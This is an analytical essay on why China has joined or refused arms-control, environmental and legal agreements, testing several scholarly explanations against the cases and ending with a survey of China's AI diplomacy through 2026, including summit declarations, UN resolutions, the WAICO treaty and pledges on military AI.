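The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines, and a 2008 convention bans cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often don't explode until someone picks them up. China has signed neither. It argues that a country with long land borders needs mines for defence, and Meier and Staack add that China will not give up either weapon while its main competitors keep theirs. The United States, Russia and India have not joined either treaty.

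China also objects to how the treaties were negotiated. Their supporters worked outside the UN's disarmament bodies, where the major military powers could have blocked the treaties. China prefers the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus and restricts mines without banning them.

Even so, China attends meetings of both treaties as an observer. It also says it has helped more than 40 countries with mine clearance and victim support since 1998, and in 2024 it launched a "Mine-Free Africa" programme. Meier and Staack read this as an attempt to win favour in developing countries without disarming. Pressure on China has weakened recently because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty out of fear of Russia.

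China gets less credit in developing countries because it rejected the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which many of them support. China has long called for abolishing nuclear weapons, but it stayed away from the negotiations, as the other nuclear powers did.

### Searching ships and announcing missile launches

The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related goods. More than 100 governments have agreed to help. They search ships in their own ports and waters, share intelligence and hold exercises. The initiative has no treaty or permanent staff.

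China says these searches may go beyond international law. The initiative's published principles limit members to existing law, so members should board a foreign ship on the high seas only with the consent of the country where it is registered. But in the Yinhe affair, China had seen ports turn a ship away until its owner agreed to a search. Joining might also have caused trouble with North Korea, which borders China and was an obvious target.

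The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, is also voluntary. Its members, now over 140, promise to show restraint in developing ballistic missiles, give advance notice of launches and outline their missile policies each year. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime drafted the code. China took part in discussions of the draft but did not sign up.

China gives notice of some launches on its own terms. It has a notification agreement with Russia, and it told selected countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. So China does not object to giving notice itself, but the code would require it to notify every member of every launch, including tests it might prefer to keep quiet.

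### The South China Sea ruling

In January 2013 the Philippines began a case against China under the Law of the Sea Convention, which China had ratified in 1996. China claims rights over most of the South China Sea, inside a boundary its maps show as the nine-dash line. It refused to take part, saying that the real dispute was about who owned the islands, which the convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded from compulsory judgment in a 2006 declaration.

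The tribunal decided it could still rule on whether China's claims to fish, oil and gas were compatible with the convention. On 12 July 2016 it found that China had no legal basis for historic rights to these resources inside the line. China called the ruling "null and void". China's objection to the tribunal's authority was arguable, but the convention lets the tribunal settle such objections itself and makes its award binding even if one side does not take part.

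China's rejection of the 2016 South China Sea ruling is the only one of these refusals that broke a legal duty it had already accepted. The ruling has no enforcement mechanism, and China has kept the military bases it built on reefs in the area. It would rather negotiate with its neighbours one at a time, which gives its size more weight, and agree on a regional code of conduct. China often excludes outside judges in advance. For example, when it joined the convention on protecting nuclear material in 1989, it opted out of the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice.

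### Suspending cooperation over Taiwan

China has also interrupted cooperation it had already begun. From 1993 it reported its arms trade every year to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary record of sales of major weapons. Gill and Medeiros note that it sent no reports in 1998 or 1999 because the United States was listing its own sales to Taiwan, which China does not accept as a separate country. China resumed reporting in 2007, after the United States stopped listing those sales.

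Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China responded by cancelling several military meetings and suspending climate talks with the United States. The climate talks resumed that November, after Xi met President Joe Biden in Bali.

China halted its nuclear consultations with the United States after one round. Officials met in November 2023, and in July 2024 China announced that it would not arrange another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. But American officials had already complained in May that China had declined a second meeting and given no substantive answer to their proposals. Taiwan may therefore have been partly an excuse, whereas China returned to the arms register once the United States had removed the cause of its complaint.

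In all these cases China suspended something voluntary. It has not left a treaty over Taiwan.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires governments to assess whether the weapons they export could help the buyer commit war crimes or other serious abuses. If the risk is too high, they must refuse the sale. China abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty. It disliked the decision to hold a vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus.

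The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in September 2013 but never ratified it, and in April 2019 Trump announced he would withdraw the signature. In September 2019 China said it was preparing to join, and it acceded in July 2020. China had seemed to wait for the United States on the chemical weapons and test ban treaties, but it joined this one after the United States had rejected it.

China could gain considerable credit by joining the treaty without having to change much. It was one of the world's five largest arms exporters, and joining let it present itself as more responsible than the largest exporter. The treaty has no inspectors, and each government judges its own sales. China says it already sold only to governments and required them not to pass the weapons on without its consent. These rules have not kept Chinese arms out of Africa's wars, and Mokry says the spread of those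 arms there may undermine China's claims to restraint.

### What the refusals share

| Refused | Would limit forces or claims China wants to keep | Would expose military secrets | China's part in making the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reductions | Yes | Yes | Could negotiate them itself |
| Landmine and cluster munition bans | Yes | A little | Little |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Yes | Yes | Boycotted the talks |
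| Proliferation Security Initiative | No | A little | None |
| Hague missile code | Hardly | A little | Discussed other countries' draft |
| South China Sea ruling | Yes | No | Helped negotiate the convention, boycotted the case |

China dislikes rules written by others, but it sometimes accepts them. It joined the NPT despite having little part in writing it, and it joined the Arms Trade Treaty despite disliking how the General Assembly adopted it. China's objection to rules written by others seems decisive mainly in the case of the Proliferation Security Initiative, where it would have supported searches led by the United States and gained little in return.

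Secrecy matters most for nuclear forces. China has accepted hundreds of chemical weapons inspections at factories and old weapons sites, but inspectors counting its missiles would see weapons it expects to need in a war.

Most of the refusals protect weapons or claims that China still wants. This explains the record better than weakness alone does, since China also refused limits on intermediate-range missiles, of which it had far more than the United States. The main exception is the test ban, which China signed after being the last country still testing. China faces no such isolation on nuclear reductions, because the United States and Russia no longer have a treaty limiting their own arsenals.

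## Competing explanations tested against the cases

Several scholars have proposed general theories to explain China's record. Most of these theories fit the agreements that required little sacrifice from China, but they differ on the few that required more, such as the nuclear test ban and the ozone agreement.

### What each explanation predicts

Samuel Kim, a political scientist who studied China's conduct at the United Nations, argued that China seeks the most benefit for the least obligation, which he called the "maxi-mini" principle. If he is right, China should join agreements that offer technology, money or status and require little in return. Accepting a demanding commitment without a comparable reward would be evidence against his explanation.

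*Status as a Reward*, an article on international law, distinguishes three kinds of reward: the gains from cooperation itself, financial or technical help, and status. If Kim's "benefit" includes all three, almost any decision to join fits his theory. Leaving out status makes the theory easier to test.

Johnston describes three processes that can lead a government to accept limits against its material interests:

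- Mimicking: a newcomer copies the other members because it does not yet know how an institution works. In Geneva, Chinese diplomats learned to write working papers and to argue technical points instead of making speeches.
- Social influence: a government gives way to win praise or avoid criticism, without changing its beliefs.
- Persuasion: officials come to believe something new. Johnston's example is the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Asian and Pacific governments discuss security. He thinks it convinced Chinese officials that the region's states could cooperate.

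Social influence best explains China's decisions to join. It predicts that China will give way when many governments whose opinion it values criticise it, even if they offer no money and threaten no penalty. Evidence that a hidden payment or threat led China to join would count against this explanation.

Kent (2007) focuses more in *Beyond Compliance* on what happens after China joins. She concludes that taking part in international bodies gradually socialises even "rogue" states. A 2008 review of the book describes the result as "deeper" cooperation, in which attitudes and domestic policies change too. If Kent is right, each new step within an agreement should be easier than the last. Frequent backsliding would be evidence against her view.

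Under two other theories, China's behavior varies by issue. Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2016) argue in *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* that a rising power invests in an agreement if it would manage badly without one. If it would manage well, it holds out for concessions when the agreement can't work without its participation, and otherwise accepts what others have built and contributes little. This theory would be hard to defend if China gave up something valuable for an agreement it could easily do without.

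In *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order* (2021), Jessica Chen Weiss and Jeremy Wallace ask how central an issue is to the Communist Party's hold on power and how divided domestic interests are. Foreign criticism should achieve least on a central issue where powerful groups agree. If those groups disagree, foreign money or pressure can help one side, but the losers may later obstruct the agreement. A concession on a central issue that no domestic group favoured would be hard to explain this way.

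American pressure is a simpler explanation, and Medeiros gives it much of the credit for China's export controls. If it is right, China should act when the United States threatens or offers something, and should have little reason to join agreements the United States rejects.

### The cases side by side

The entries in this table are rough judgements. "Payment" includes technology and trade licences, and "isolation" means how far staying out set China apart, or would have set it apart, from other major governments.

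| Case | Cost to forces or growth | Payment | Penalty for staying out | Isolation | US pressure | Expertise | Intrusive checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1984 | Low | Reactor technology | Slight | Some | Slight | Low | Few sites | Joined |
| Biological weapons ban, 1984 | Low | None | None | Some | None | Low | None | Joined |
| Montreal Protocol, 1991 | Medium | Yes | Trade bans | Some | Slight | Growing | None | Joined after winning aid |
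| NPT, 1992 | Low | None | Slight | High | Some | Growing | None new | Joined |
| Missile pledges, 1992–2000 | Low | Satellite launches | Sanctions | Some | High | Growing | None | Promised, kept in part |
| Test ban, 1996 | High | None | Some Japanese aid | High | Some | High | Yes, once in force | Signed, not ratified |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1997 | Low | Japan's cleanup | Trade bans | Some | Slight | High | Extensive | Joined |
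| Nuclear pledge on Iran, 1997 | Low | Reactor agreement | Slight | Slight | High | High | None | Promised, mostly kept |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2004 | Low | Easier reactor purchases | Slight | Some | Some | High | None | Joined |
| Paris Agreement, 2016 | Low | None | None | High | Some | High | Expert review | Joined |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2020 | Low | None | None | Slight | None | High | None | Joined |
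| Kigali Amendment, 2021 | Medium | Yes | Trade ban from 2033 | Slight | Slight | High | Slight | Joined |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Medium | None | None | Slight | None | High | Slight | Refused |
| Nuclear reductions | High | None | None | Slight | High | High | Extensive | Refused |

Cost fits the results best. China accepted every low-cost commitment in the table, and the two agreements it refused would have cost it more. The two medium-cost agreements it accepted both came with money. Some of this fit may come from hindsight, because an agreement can look low-cost because China joined it and lived with it comfortably.

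Expertise does not explain why China joined some agreements and refused others. Intrusive checks don't explain it either, since China accepted them for chemical weapons it said it no longer had.

### Where several explanations fit

Kim's principle explains why China found the terms of the NPT, the Paris Agreement and the agreements of the 1980s acceptable, but it is weaker at explaining when China joined. The NPT's terms were as good for China in the 1970s as in 1992, but China joined only after France decided to. Social influence explains why China accepted the terms when it did.

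A smaller example shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In August 1995 the ASEAN Regional Forum encouraged its members to publish statements of their defence policy. China issued its first arms control paper three months later. Gill and Medeiros think concern for its image, particularly among its neighbours, played an important part. But they also note that most of the information was already public, so China gained some goodwill while revealing little that was new, as Kim would predict.

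### The ozone agreement and the methyl bromide delay

Kastner and colleagues' theory explains the ozone case better. Zhao and Ortolano point out that China was the largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals in the developing world and could expand quickly, so the other parties needed it to join. In 1989 China could still manage outside the treaty, but the coming trade bans would soon make that harder. The theory predicts that China would hold out for concessions and then settle before its position got worse, which is roughly what happened.

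Kim's principle also predicts that China would ask for money. It explains less well why Chinese officials then wanted to phase out the country's chemicals well ahead of the deadlines, because a country seeking the least obligation should wait until the last permitted date. Zhao and Ortolano report that the officials thought early action would be cheaper and feared that donors would stop paying if interest in the treaty faded.

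Kent could cite improvements in China's enforcement after 1997. But in 1996 the government still said it would comply only if "sufficient funds are made available", so its cooperation remained partly conditional on funding. Zhao and Ortolano also stress that the environment agency wanted wider responsibilities, and an agency can become committed to a treaty for that reason without anyone's values changing.

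Methyl bromide is a better test of Kent's theory. By the time the pesticide came up, China had experience with the treaty, a working relationship with the Fund and officials who supported the new limits. If Kent is right, accepting the limits should have been easier than joining in 1991, but China took more than ten years to do so. Weiss and Wallace's framework explains the difference, because this time no industry was pressing China to accept them.

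### The test ban and the landmine ban

The test ban is the strongest evidence for social influence, because China gave up so much with no payment and little threat of a penalty. Kim's principle can explain the signature only if China had already finished the tests it needed, or if the benefit was mostly status. The theory of Kastner and colleagues explains why China bargained hard, since the treaty could not take effect without China, but not why China then signed for so little in return.

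Weiss and Wallace's framework does not give a clear prediction in this case. The nuclear arsenal is surely close to the centre of the party's security, which suggests China would resist. But the army and the Foreign Ministry disagreed, so foreign criticism could have strengthened the ministry. Because the framework has no way to weigh an issue's centrality against domestic division, it could have explained a refusal just as well.

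In a review of Johnston's book, the French political scientist David Ambrosetti objects to its sharp distinction between reputation and material power. He argues that officials with a good reputation can often obtain more resources, and that powerful governments can organise criticism that appears to come from everyone. The first objection is hard to test. The second is weaker in the case of the test ban, because many of the critics were developing countries with their own reasons for wanting the tests to stop.

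In Johnston's other main case of social influence, also from 1996, China accepted revised rules on landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The rules set manufacturing standards to reduce the harm to civilians. The cost fell on the Chinese army, which made money from selling mines. Yet China refused the complete ban on anti-personnel mines a year later.

Ambrosetti suggests that criticism over the ban was less effective because campaigners had worked outside normal negotiations between governments. This is plausible, since China did give way on mines in a forum it respected. But the ban would also have required the army to give up more, so Kim's principle explains the refusal just as well as social influence does.

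### Where American pressure matters most

Social influence can't easily explain China's nuclear pledge on Iran, because a confidential letter could not win China much praise from other countries. American pressure explains it better, although Kim could reply that China gave up little.

The missile pledges look like the "hold-up" strategy, since China could undermine the controls from outside and won concessions in return for promises. In the table of contents of their later book, Kastner, Pearson and Rector describe China's approach to nuclear nonproliferation as "accept", with selective investment in the North Korean issue. That label fits the NPT better than it fits the missile bargains.

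American pressure explains only part of the record. China joined the biological weapons ban without it, stayed in the Paris Agreement after the United States left, and joined the Arms Trade Treaty a year after President Trump rejected it. China has not changed its position on nuclear reductions despite strong American pressure. The pressure seems to have worked on sales that China could afford to lose.

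### Why the evidence cannot settle the matter

The table has 14 cases and seven conditions. Even if each condition could only be present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, so most do not appear in the table. For example, no case combines a heavy military sacrifice by China with a large payment to it, so we cannot tell from these cases whether payment could persuade China to limit its weapons.

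The cases are also linked. China joined the Montreal Protocol and the NPT and made its first general missile pledge within nine months, while it was trying to recover from the isolation that followed Tiananmen. The test ban, the chemical weapons ban and the pledge on Iran came within 14 months, when many of the same diplomats were involved and China wanted better relations with the United States. If one decision by the leadership lay behind each group, these six cases are closer to two independent cases.

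Much of the evidence about motives comes from interviews. Johnston conducted more than 120 with Chinese and foreign officials. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, notes that these interviews were anonymous and took place between 1996 and 2001, and asks how far Chinese thinking has changed since. Zhao and Ortolano interviewed many of their officials in 1997, six years after China joined the ozone treaty. Diplomats and environmental officials had won the arguments they were describing, so they had some reason to exaggerate the importance of China's image or its global duties. Outsiders cannot check these accounts without the leadership's own records.

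Theories of socialisation can also miss how newcomers change the other participants. Olson complains that Johnston ignores these changes. *Pathways to Socialisation*, a study of peacekeeping and development aid, likewise questions the idea that established powers teach and newcomers learn. The climate negotiations support this criticism. China looked more cooperative in 2015 partly because the treaty had moved towards its position.

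### Do the older findings hold under Xi Jinping?

Most of these theories rest on evidence from before Xi took power in 2012. *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command* (2025) argues that he broke with his predecessors. Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao wanted a peaceful world in which China could grow, and that growth required foreign capital and technology. Xi inherited the wealth and power they built and has used them more assertively. If this is right, Johnston's findings describe a government that had more to gain from approval than the present one does.

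The break is less clear in what China's leaders say. Chatham House (2025) finds that Xi defines his global initiatives in opposition to the United States, but that Jiang already used terms such as "hegemony" and "Cold War mentality" in the 1990s. China signed the test ban in that decade, so hostile language about American power is not a reliable sign that China will refuse an agreement.

Greater power probably matters more than the language. Jones and Yeo (2022) argue that strong states can choose which treaty rules to follow, and that China is starting to do so. The theory of Kastner and colleagues also supports this explanation. It predicts that China will hold out for concessions more often, because it can now manage without many agreements that cannot work without China. But China's rise could also make it want some agreements to succeed. In their book, Kastner and colleagues describe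 China's climate policy as moving from "hold-up to invest".

In a seminar on her forthcoming book, reported in Stanford APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, Weiss argued that disagreements within the party over priorities still shape China's behaviour abroad. Johnston (2019), in *China in a World of Orders*, advises against asking whether China accepts or rejects a single American-led order, because China supports the rules in some fields and opposes them in others.

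American withdrawals have changed China's incentives again. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China's Approach to Global Governance* (2026) argues that the withdrawals let China present itself as the true champion of multilateralism. China can now win that reputation by staying in agreements it has already joined, without accepting new limits.

Under Xi, China has continued to join agreements that require little of it or come with funding. It has not accepted another verified limit on weapons it was still improving. But it has also not been as isolated as it was in 1996, so it is unknown whether Xi would accept such a limit under that much pressure.

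## What China has signed, proposed and declined on AI since 2023

China has taken part in most of the international diplomacy on AI since 2023. It has endorsed political declarations, supported UN resolutions and published its own proposals, but it has turned down several texts on military AI. In July 2026 it signed its first AI treaty, which creates an international organisation in Shanghai. Few of these documents require any government to give something up, so they are a much weaker test of China's willingness to accept limits than the nuclear test ban was.

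### Summit declarations

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, over the objections of some British politicians. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and joined 27 other countries and the European Union in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warns that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The endorsing governments "resolve to work together" on such risks, but each may classify them according to its own circumstances. By endorsing the declaration, China acknowledged these risks but did not commit to any specific measures.

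On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two main government texts, and China endorsed neither. Only ten countries and the EU joined the leaders' declaration, which mentioned protecting "democratic values". The ministers' statement had wider support, from 27 countries and the EU. These governments said they would work out when a model's risks become severe, for example because it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or could evade human oversight. China had a chance to endorse this statement, since a Chinese representative attended the ministers' meeting. China could have been put off because the statement went further on dangerous capabilities than Bletchley had, or because it was left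 out of the summit's leaders' session.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China endorsed a statement that called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" but said little about catastrophic risks. About 60 governments and organisations supported it, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while Britain complained that the statement did not properly address national security. A year later in Delhi, all three countries endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary schemes to spread the benefits of AI.

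The table adds a parallel series of summits on military AI, known as REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Text | Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Military AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI safety | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | AI safety | Declined | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Military AI | Declined | Endorsed |
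| Paris, February 2025 | AI in general | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Military AI | Declined | Declined |
| Delhi, February 2026 | AI in general | Endorsed | Endorsed |

China has endorsed every broad text here and declined the more detailed ones. It chose differently from the United States in three of seven cases, so it was not simply copying US decisions.

### At the United Nations

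General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations, so supporting one commits a government to little. The Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI in March 2024, without a vote. The United States drafted it, and China was among more than 120 sponsors. Its firmest passage calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution in the same way, with the United States among the sponsors. The resolution is about helping developing countries that lack computing power, skills and data. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, a mild complaint about American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Both resolutions leave out military AI, which made it easier for the two governments to support each other's text.

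In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two new bodies by consensus. One is a panel of 40 scientists, who serve as individuals and write a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views and the co-chairs write a summary. Neither body can inspect a laboratory or tell a government what to do, and neither deals with military AI.

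The Assembly approved the panel's members on 12 February 2026 despite strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote was 117 to 2, with China in favour. The members include two Chinese experts, including Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business.

China gained from the contrast with the United States. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". China could appear to defend the UN by voting for a panel that had no power over China.

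### China's own proposals

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back. It also says that AI should always remain under human control, that governments should test systems according to their risk, and that countries should discuss an international AI institution within the UN. These are recommendations, with no deadlines or way to check compliance.

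The first half of this list resembles China's long-standing complaints about export-control groups. The second half is closer to what Western governments were saying at the time, which helps explain why China could endorse the Bletchley Declaration so easily.

China followed this with a longer plan in July 2025, three days after the United States published an AI strategy that promised American dominance. The Chinese plan describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Most of its 13 points concern development, including computing infrastructure, data, technical standards and the use of AI in public services. The point on safety proposes testing for risks, sharing information about threats and creating a way to respond to emergencies, but China did not offer to let foreigners test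 its models.

China has taken the same ideas to groups where it has more influence. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional body that also includes Russia and India, adopted an AI text calling for "a balance between development and security". Members are to coordinate their governance rules and standards, but on the basis of "respecting national sovereignty", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

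### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On the day the action plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. In June 2026 the government announced that it was stepping up preparations (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). According to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), no country had formally said it would join until the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July.

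Twenty-nine countries signed that day. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian states (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)). The Asian signatories included Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. None of the named signatories belongs to the G7 group of rich democracies.

More countries signed at the end of July. China's foreign ministry reported the signatures of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. With the original 29, that makes 37, but by November the ministry counted 38 founding members. Either another country had signed, or the ministry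 had not included China in the 29.

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement ...* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. According to Xinhua, the agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. Nothing on that list suggests that the agreement limits the AI systems members may build or provides for inspecting them.

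In the same report, Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation and tells possible members that joining will not bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on any country's AI development. Members also remain free to work with non-members. The IAEA also required little of China in 1984, but unlike WAICO, it had inspectors whom a government could invite in.

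WAICO will mainly provide practical help. Its first priority is to train people and give developing countries better access to AI. It will also match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a group of mostly ex-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software among WAICO's functions (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). The work on standards may matter most to Chinese companies, because a country that adopts standards compatible with Chinese products will find it easier to keep buying those products.

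The day after the signing, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and said China would help 30 countries use its AI system for weather warnings, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China once demanded side payments to join the ozone agreement and now offers them, although the amounts are small and other members have no costly duties that call for compensation.

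China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)), 113 days after China signed it. This was faster than the 134 days China took to ratify the Paris Agreement. The decision, which Xinhua published in full, is one sentence long and attaches no reservation. Three days later, Xinhua reported, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had been the first country to ratify and that this showed its "firm commitment". The organisation was not yet fully operating, and China was still inviting others to join (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)).

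The speed is weak evidence of how China would treat a demanding agreement, because China proposed this one, will host the organisation and has promised its members that it will not hinder their AI industries. Although China wants the UN to lead on AI, it has built WAICO outside the UN. China says WAICO will support the UN, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. WAICO is also inviting new members, unlike the export-control clubs. But China will have more influence in an organisation it founded than in the General Assembly, where it has one vote among 193.

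A more demanding AI treaty already existed when China proposed WAICO. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI, and to consider whether to ban some uses, but it exempts activities that protect national security. The signatories include Canada, Japan and Israel, and the EU ratified it in May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Georgia has signed both this convention and the WAICO agreement.

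China has not signed the European convention, but this was hardly a refusal. China did not help draft it, and countries that did not help can join only by invitation once the convention is in force.

### Military AI

China was more cooperative on military AI at first than it has been since. At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, it joined about 60 other countries in endorsing a "call to action" that invited governments to study military AI and draw up national strategies for using it responsibly. The United States used the same summit to launch its own declaration, with more detailed guidelines on testing and human responsibility. Dozens of countries have endorsed it, but China has not.

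At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action". China took part but did not endorse it. The blueprint called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. Taken literally, this could cover the analysis of warning data as well as the decision to launch. A government that wants AI to help it detect incoming missiles might hesitate to accept this wording.

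Support fell sharply at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present accepted its 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. China and the United States both declined. China's refusal therefore drew less criticism than it might have in Seoul, where the United States endorsed the summit's document.

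In 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Autonomous weapons can choose and attack targets without a human decision, but China's definition covered only those that met five conditions, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn to go beyond what humans expected of it. An army would have little use for such a weapon, so China could support a ban without giving up any drone it was likely to build. In December 2023 it abstained on the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which 152 countries supported.

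On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, so China could have blocked the decision but did not. This is a modest sign of cooperation, but China did not have to show how far it would go, since the United States wanted a non-binding result and Russia also resisted binding rules. The first real test will be how the text defines these weapons, because a definition anything like China's five conditions would prohibit very little.

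### Agreements with the United States

In November 2023 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in California that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and did not issue a joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, but China had not.

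China had declined the Seoul blueprint only two months earlier. The Lima sentence is narrower. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, leaving each government free to use AI for early warning, planning and choosing targets. It also came from a private agreement between two leaders, which gave China equal standing.

Outsiders cannot verify the Lima promise, and it probably required no change in China's practice. The Chinese leadership has always kept tight control of its nuclear weapons and would have little reason to let a machine decide whether to use them. Still, the promise sets a new limit. If China's forces later wanted to automate retaliation, for fear that an American strike would kill the leadership first, they would have to break or reinterpret something Xi had said publicly.

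In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could help if, for example, an AI agent from one country broke into a computer system in the other and the victim had to decide whether the break-in was an attack. The agreement does not restrict what either country builds, and the channel's value depends on whether officials answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

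AI came up again at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. Xi urged countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules. An American official said there had also been agreement on keeping humans involved in military decisions.

That agreement seems broader than the Lima statement because it concerns military decisions in general. But "involvement" is weaker than "control". An officer with a few seconds to approve a target chosen by software is involved in the decision but doesn't really control it. The evidence is also weaker, because it comes from an official's description rather than wording that both governments have published. Similar one-sided accounts led to the disputes over China's missile pledges in the 1990s.

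The two governments had also planned a dialogue on AI for November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Xi and Trump disagree about whether international rules are desirable, which leaves few subjects for their officials to discuss. The most likely are preventing accidents and keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, because neither requires a global regulator.

### What Chinese companies have promised

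The Chinese company Zhipu AI made a firmer promise in Seoul than its government did. It was among the 16 companies that accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks and to "not develop or deploy" any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

This is the only text here in which a Chinese organisation accepts that it might have to stop building a model. But each company sets its own thresholds and faces no penalty for ignoring them. The companies were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu missed that deadline.

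Many more Chinese companies have made a domestic pledge. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, accepted safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about what their systems can do. These commitments resemble those Western companies made in Seoul, but they don't include the promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks can't be reduced enough. They may still influence what the companies do, because companies in China have good reason to stay on friendly terms with a body the government supports.

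### Which steps limit what China may build or deploy

| Step | Force | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | Treaty, ratified by China | No known limit on AI systems |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Political promise | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons |
| General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Recommendation | Civil AI that cannot comply with human rights law |
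| Bletchley, Paris and Delhi declarations | Political statements | Nothing specific |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | Political agreement | Nothing; it concerns communication |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Models above a company's own risk thresholds |
| Rules on generative AI services, 2023 | Chinese law | Services offered to the public in China |

China's only treaty on AI places no known limit on its technology. The clearest limit China has accepted is a promise made outside any treaty. No international commitment restricts the size or ability of the models the Chinese government may train.

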